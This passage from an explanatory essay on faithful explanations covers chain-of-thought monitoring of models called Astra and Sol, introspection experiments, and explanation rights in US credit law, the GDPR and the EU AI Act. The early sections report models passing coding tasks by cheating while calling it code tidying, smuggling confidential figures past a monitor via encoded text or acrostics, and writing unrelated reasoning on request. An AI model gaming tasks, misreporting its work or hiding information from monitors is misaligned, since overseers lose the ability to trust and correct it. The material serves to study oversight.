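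The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero. The score isn't quite a measure of faithfulness, because it also depends on how capable the monitor is. A monitor may be good enough to infer that a hint mattered when the reasoning doesn't say so, or poor enough to misread a faithful account.

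Astra scored lower than Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less and more often wrote nothing or nearly nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, the gap narrowed as the chains got longer, and in several tests it mostly closed. At the medium effort setting, where Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, Astra did worse on almost every test.

In two tests, Astra's reasoning remained less revealing than Sol's even when it was long. One of these, a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", repeats Turpin's finding with a model three years newer. The added cue shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. Oddly, Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the cue more often than Sol's did, even though its reasoning was less revealing.

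On programming tasks that Astra could pass only by cheating, it also tended to describe the workaround as ordinary code tidying, while Sol more openly described getting around the restriction. OpenAI thinks this is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but does not regard it as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

A monitor that saw only the models' actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this was a real improvement, as with the health questions, but part came from Astra being worse at hiding information. In one test the models had to smuggle confidential figures out in a document, and both succeeded. Astra scored higher because it used conspicuous blocks of encoded text, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

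The health questions and the comparisons by length come from the part of the system card in which the testers gave the model no incentive to evade the monitor. The decline in monitorability is therefore relevant to ordinary use, even if Astra misbehaves less often than Sol, as OpenAI's other tests indicate. OpenAI's launch announcement, however, says the evidence for the decline comes from tests that explicitly asked Astra to evade monitoring, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also calls the findings largely adversarial.

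### Reasoning written to order

Astra is also better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like. The testers gave models a question and an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, the testers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model not to think about the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its chain of thought, then gave the right answer. Cutting or altering that text would presumably not have changed the answer.

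OpenAI is investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the model by grading its chain of thought. Such grading could have taught the model to write what graders like. The ability grew during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning. When the testers prevented Astra from writing out its reasoning, it could still do many more tasks than earlier models, including ones that require an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can do this way, measured by how long they take humans, may have grown about tenfold. If that figure is comparable with Redwood Research's, the increase equals more than three years of progress at the earlier rate.

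The reply about difficult tasks still holds for Astra, as far as anyone has been able to test. OpenAI found no sign that it can conceal reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. When a task required written steps, the steps were apparently visible. The model could write about the mug and the sunlight because it could answer a trivia question without written steps.

### Asking a model how it weighs facts

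Experimenters can also ask a model directly what drives its decisions, which the model needs some form of self-knowledge to answer. To check its answer, the experimenters need to know the right one. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues solved this problem in 2025 by choosing for themselves what would drive the model's decisions.

*Self-Interpretability* trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between pairs of options, such as two apartments or two loans, on behalf of invented characters. Each character had its own randomly chosen weights for five features. For loans, one character might care a great deal about the interest rate and rather dislike a long term. The models saw the choices but not the weights. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they had weighed each feature when choosing for each character, and compared these reports with weights estimated from the models' choices.

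The correlation was about 0.5 for both models, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that the reports account for, here about a quarter. The original models, without this training, could not report the weights, so the weights could not simply be inferred from the questions. Common sense couldn't have supplied them either, because they were random. In the human studies, by contrast, people's accounts of their own judgements were mostly no better than an outsider's guess.

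The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for some of the characters. For characters left out of this second round of training, the correlation rose to about 0.75, which accounts for a little over half of the variation. Reports also became more accurate for decisions with no planted weights. A bank could use the same method to check a language model's account of how it weighs missed payments against debt, if it first measured the weights from decisions. But a list of weights cannot represent the product term in the loan example.

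A model might also produce such reports without looking inward, by recalling or imagining its own choices and drawing conclusions from them as any observer could. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict itself better than an observer can. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as the second letter of the word it would give, and trained another model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. So Llama had used something that was not in the record of its past behaviour. The researchers found this advantage only on simple tasks, not on longer ones such as predicting a property of a story the model would write.

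### Detecting a planted thought

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested more directly whether a model can notice what is happening in its own activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a given word and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern associated with that word's concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

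With the pattern for text in capital letters injected, Claude Opus 4.1 reported what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything on that theme. The order matters because a model that had already written about shouting could infer the injected concept from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

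Another control tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to answer yes. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking factual questions whose answer is no, and the model still answered no. The model failed to detect weak patterns and produced confused text when they were very strong. The 20% comes from the most favourable settings, so the rate for a concept that arises naturally during a decision could be quite different.

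Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the swapped photographs of the choice blindness studies. He asked Claude for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence about a crooked painting, but filled in the answer himself with the unrelated word "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually apologised and called the word an accident. When he repeated the test with the pattern for "bread" added to the activations from before the answer, Claude more often accepted the word as its own choice. Its response evidently drew on something about its earlier state, and not just on whether the word suited the sentence. But the explanations it gave for having chosen "bread" were invented, since the word had come from Lindsey.

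## Explanations given by deployed decision systems under law

People in the United States have a legal right to know why a lender refused them credit, and people in the European Union have a similar right in some circumstances. The American rules date from the 1970s, when loan officers and simple point systems made credit decisions. Lenders now have to apply the same rules to trained models.

### Reason codes in American credit law

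The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate, and in 1976 Congress added a duty to give reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice that either states the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

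The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to give their actual reasons for refusing credit, even if the applicant can't see how those reasons relate to creditworthiness. Its example is the age of the applicant's car. A lender therefore has to name the causes of the refusal, whether or not they are also normative reasons. If a bank marked people down for driving a red car, it would have to say so, but it wouldn't have to explain how or why the car counted against them.

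Lenders have traditionally used scorecards, which award points for each fact about an applicant and add them up. To explain a refusal, a lender can compare the applicant's points for each fact with the average among applicants who barely passed. Suppose those applicants average 31 points for payment history and 22 for debt, while the refused applicant gets 10 and 5. She falls 21 points short on payment history and 17 on debt, so these are the first and second reasons. The commentary on Regulation B also allows a comparison with all applicants, and it states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender then looks up a standard phrase for each reason, known as a reason code. On the regulation's sample form, missed payments become "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and high debt becomes "Excessive obligations in relation to income".

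This method relies on each fact having its own points. In the loan example, the 0.4 in the product term belongs to both facts together. The applicants who barely pass have missed payments but not high debt, and their predicted risk is 0.3. The refused applicant differs from them only in her debt, so her notice would list debt and omit the missed payments, although the bank would have approved her without them. Shapley scores that compare her with someone who has neither missed payments nor high debt would put missed payments first. The commentary forbids lenders to omit a principal reason, but its methods don't identify the principal reasons when two facts matter only in combination.

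Even with both codes on the notice, the applicant wouldn't learn that the bank lends to people who have only one of the two problems, or how much debt counts as high. She might conclude that she has to wait until her missed payments no longer count, when paying off some debt would be enough. She also wouldn't learn that payments missed in hospital counted like any others. A letter like Ződi's, which states the bank's rule and the default rates behind it, would give her much more to dispute.

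### Guidance that regulators have withdrawn

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. According to a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), this duty applies even if a model is so opaque that the lender can't accurately identify its reasons. Such a lender would have to stop using the model for credit decisions. A footnote in the circular adds that tools that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which amounts to requiring faithful explanations.

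In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not choose reasons from the sample form when none of them accurately described the real one. If a lender cut someone's credit because of what they had bought and where, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The lender should name the kind of shop or purchase that counted against the borrower.

Neither circular is in force in 2026. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 documents. *Federal Regulatory Developments*, from the law firm WBK, reports that these included several on notices for refusals based on AI or complex models, and that the CFPB might reissue some later.

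Withdrawing a circular doesn't repeal the law it interpreted, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) adds that courts, state regulators and people suing lenders may already have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents. But lenders no longer face an explicit federal statement that a model's complexity doesn't excuse them from giving those reasons.

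The demand for accuracy is difficult to enforce. A regulator can see from a notice whether its reasons are specific, but checking whether they are accurate requires running the model again with the facts changed, which the applicant can't do.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, but people can then demand human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 15, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, in the introductory text. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights by themselves.

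Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it didn't. They pointed out that legislators had left a requirement to explain decisions out of Article 22. They also argued that "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the regulation does require, meant a general description of the system, which a company could write before making any decisions about people. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people to use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

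On the narrow reading, the refused applicant could learn only that the bank considers payment history and debt. On the broader reading, the bank would also have to explain how those facts led it to refuse her.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a ten-euro-a-month contract to a customer identified only as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

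Dun & Bradstreet scored CK and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation didn't allow her to understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The firm provided nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough, so CK went back to court.

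There were also signs that the firm's information was wrong. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that CK had a good credit score. The same assessment could hardly have produced both that score and the refusal.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to decide what information CK needed. This included the data about her that the firm had used, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the firm would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list would have tested the explanation's faithfulness, because if the firm had described its rule correctly, anyone who applied the rule to the data behind those scores should get the same results.

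According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm doesn't meet this standard, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* (2025) interprets the judgment to mean that a detailed description of every step fails for the same reason. The Court suggested that a company could instead give a counterfactual explanation, telling people how far different data would have led to a different result.

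A bank that used the loan model therefore couldn't satisfy the Court by sending the applicant the model's formula. The bank could instead tell her that it would have lent to her if she hadn't had high debt, or if she hadn't missed payments.

If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must still give the disputed material, which can include the formula, to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An official who has the formula can check the simple explanation against it. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. The CJEU left it to the Austrian court to apply the ruling, more than five years after CK had first won.

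### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only if a computer made the decision. In a 2023 case about the German firm SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The right still doesn't cover cases like Herbert's, in which a manager considers a system's ranking and then decides for himself.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include systems for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the people requesting an explanation, and they must consider it harmful to their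 health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act a few days earlier. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment postpones the main duties for systems listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. It doesn't mention Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that duties the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026.

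Article 86 of the EU AI Act may have little effect before December 2027, because Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit assessment, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed duties begin, the Act generally applies to its suppliers and users only once its design changes significantly. A lender that kept its old credit model might therefore avoid Article 86 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

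### What people are actually told

CK's explanation is public because she spent years in court over it. Most people never find out whether the explanation they received was true, and outside researchers can rarely run a company's model to check.

In a 2018 study, *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Athanasios Andreou and colleagues tested the explanations that Facebook gave users who clicked on an advertisement to learn why they were seeing it. The researchers bought advertisements, chose which characteristics to target, and compared these with the explanations users received. When they targeted several characteristics, the explanation mentioned at most one besides age, sex and location, and this tended to be the most common one. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding a harmless one that most people meet. The researchers concluded that the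 explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

Advertising is much simpler than lending because the advertiser chooses the criteria directly. But the same kind of omission could occur in an adverse action notice, where the lender also selects a few reasons from a longer list. A study of the notices alone could establish whether they were specific and easy to understand, but would not detect the omission.

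### Three algorithms in the French administration

French public bodies also have to explain their algorithms, and some have been unusually open with researchers. In *The Relations Between Pedagogical and Scientific Explanations of Algorithms*, Pégny (2020) examined three of their systems in collaboration with the government's open-data team.

The simplest system calculated the housing tax, a local tax that France has since mostly abolished. It used written rules and no machine learning, yet a member of parliament told a public hearing that he had never understood his own tax bill. The calculation began with the state's estimate of what a home could be rented for, and taxpayers couldn't see where that figure came from. Tax officials reported that only one or two people a year had complained about the calculation, usually retired mathematics professors, and that the complaints stopped after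 an online simulator appeared. Pégny doubts that the lack of complaints shows that taxpayers understood the calculation, since they may have given up or not dared to object.

The second system allocates donor hearts. Its rules are short and public, but they use about 40 variables, and surgeons who work with it typically remember between 10 and 20. One variable measures kidney function, and Pégny needed a specialist's help to learn why it is included. Failing kidneys make a case more urgent and can also be a sign of a failing heart. The public documents also don't explain the fixed numbers in the rules. For example, patients under 18 get priority because 18 is the legal age of majority, and the number has no particular medical meaning. As with MYCIN's rules, someone can follow these exactly without knowing what justifies them.

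The third, CibNav, uses machine learning to predict which commercial ships are at risk of an accident, so that inspectors can visit those first. Its developers first tried a decision tree, which is supposed to be easy to read, but it grew to 49 levels, and even they struggled to see how a given fact affected a ship's score. This was clearer in a model that Pégny describes as a black box, because that model mostly adds up separate effects.

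Explanations helped the developers while they were still building the system. An early version treated longer ships as much more dangerous. Inspectors thought this overstated the difference, because captains of small ships report fewer of their incidents, so the developers checked the data for bias. The inspectors also suggested adding crew turnover, since high turnover is often a sign of bad conditions on board. They hardly ever opened the written documentation, but they often asked how a score would change if, say, the ship were shorter.

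The developer hoped such answers would let inspectors prove the model wrong and give them the confidence to overrule it. Pégny wrote when the inspectors had only just begun to use CibNav, so the study does not show whether this happened. It relies largely on the developer's account, and Pégny did not test whether the explanations matched the model's calculations. The study is better evidence that people who know the subject can use explanations to find faults.

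### Whether the law should ask for something else

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that a right to explanations of AI decisions could do more harm than good. They start with what giving reasons does in law. A judge who has to write down reasons for others to read will usually decide more carefully. Giving reasons also helps the losing side to appeal, shows respect for people as autonomous agents, and makes people more willing to accept the decision-maker's authority.

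An explanation tool doesn't make a model more careful, because the model's output doesn't depend on the explanation that follows. Feature scores and charts don't help much with an appeal either, since most people would need an expert to interpret them. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also question whether a machine can show anyone respect. But explanations can be very effective at strengthening authority, and this worries them most, because language models can write convincing explanations even for wrong answers. They cite a 2017 survey which found that research on persuading users had grown sharply, while research on showing how systems worked had levelled off or declined.

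Legal systems sometimes accept decisions without stated reasons. *AI Explainability Reconstructed* (2023) discusses jurors, who usually give none but are restrained by deliberation and the need to reach a unanimous verdict. In *Lost in Translation*, a shorter version published as an article, Wasserman-Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2024) urge regulators to reconsider the right to explanation.

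*The Case Against Explainability* doesn't propose a replacement, but the jury example suggests that the law could restrain models by other means, such as testing. A regulator could require a bank to show how often its model is wrong and for whom, and to give applicants an easy way to have a decision reversed. Pégny suggests that public bodies should perhaps not use a predictive model for important decisions unless they can collect data on how its predictions turn out. These data are easy to collect for French ship inspections, because inspectors record their findings on a tablet. By contrast, when journalists investigated COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, nobody was systematically collecting such data across the states that used it. The doctor in charge of the French heart algorithm warned Pégny that focusing on explanations can give too much weight to what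 people expected of a system before they used it.

Defenders of a right to explanation reply that people can't contest a decision if they don't know its grounds. An applicant who learns only that the model is 90% accurate doesn't know what to argue in an appeal. The CJEU reasoned similarly when it required an explanation that enables people to understand and challenge the decision.

CibNav also counts against the claim that explanations can't improve decisions. Its explanations led the developers to correct the model, although producing them did not in itself make the model decide any better. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations may have some effect on the people around a model, but they expect it to be small.

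Testing and explanation also reveal different mistakes. Detecting a model that wrongly refuses people from one district requires figures from many cases, as with the judge who cites lack of remorse only when sentencing Black defendants. But if a clerk puts a stranger's missed payments into an applicant's file, the model still works as intended, and a test of its accuracy is unlikely to reveal the error. The applicant would notice it as soon as she read "missed payments" in her letter.
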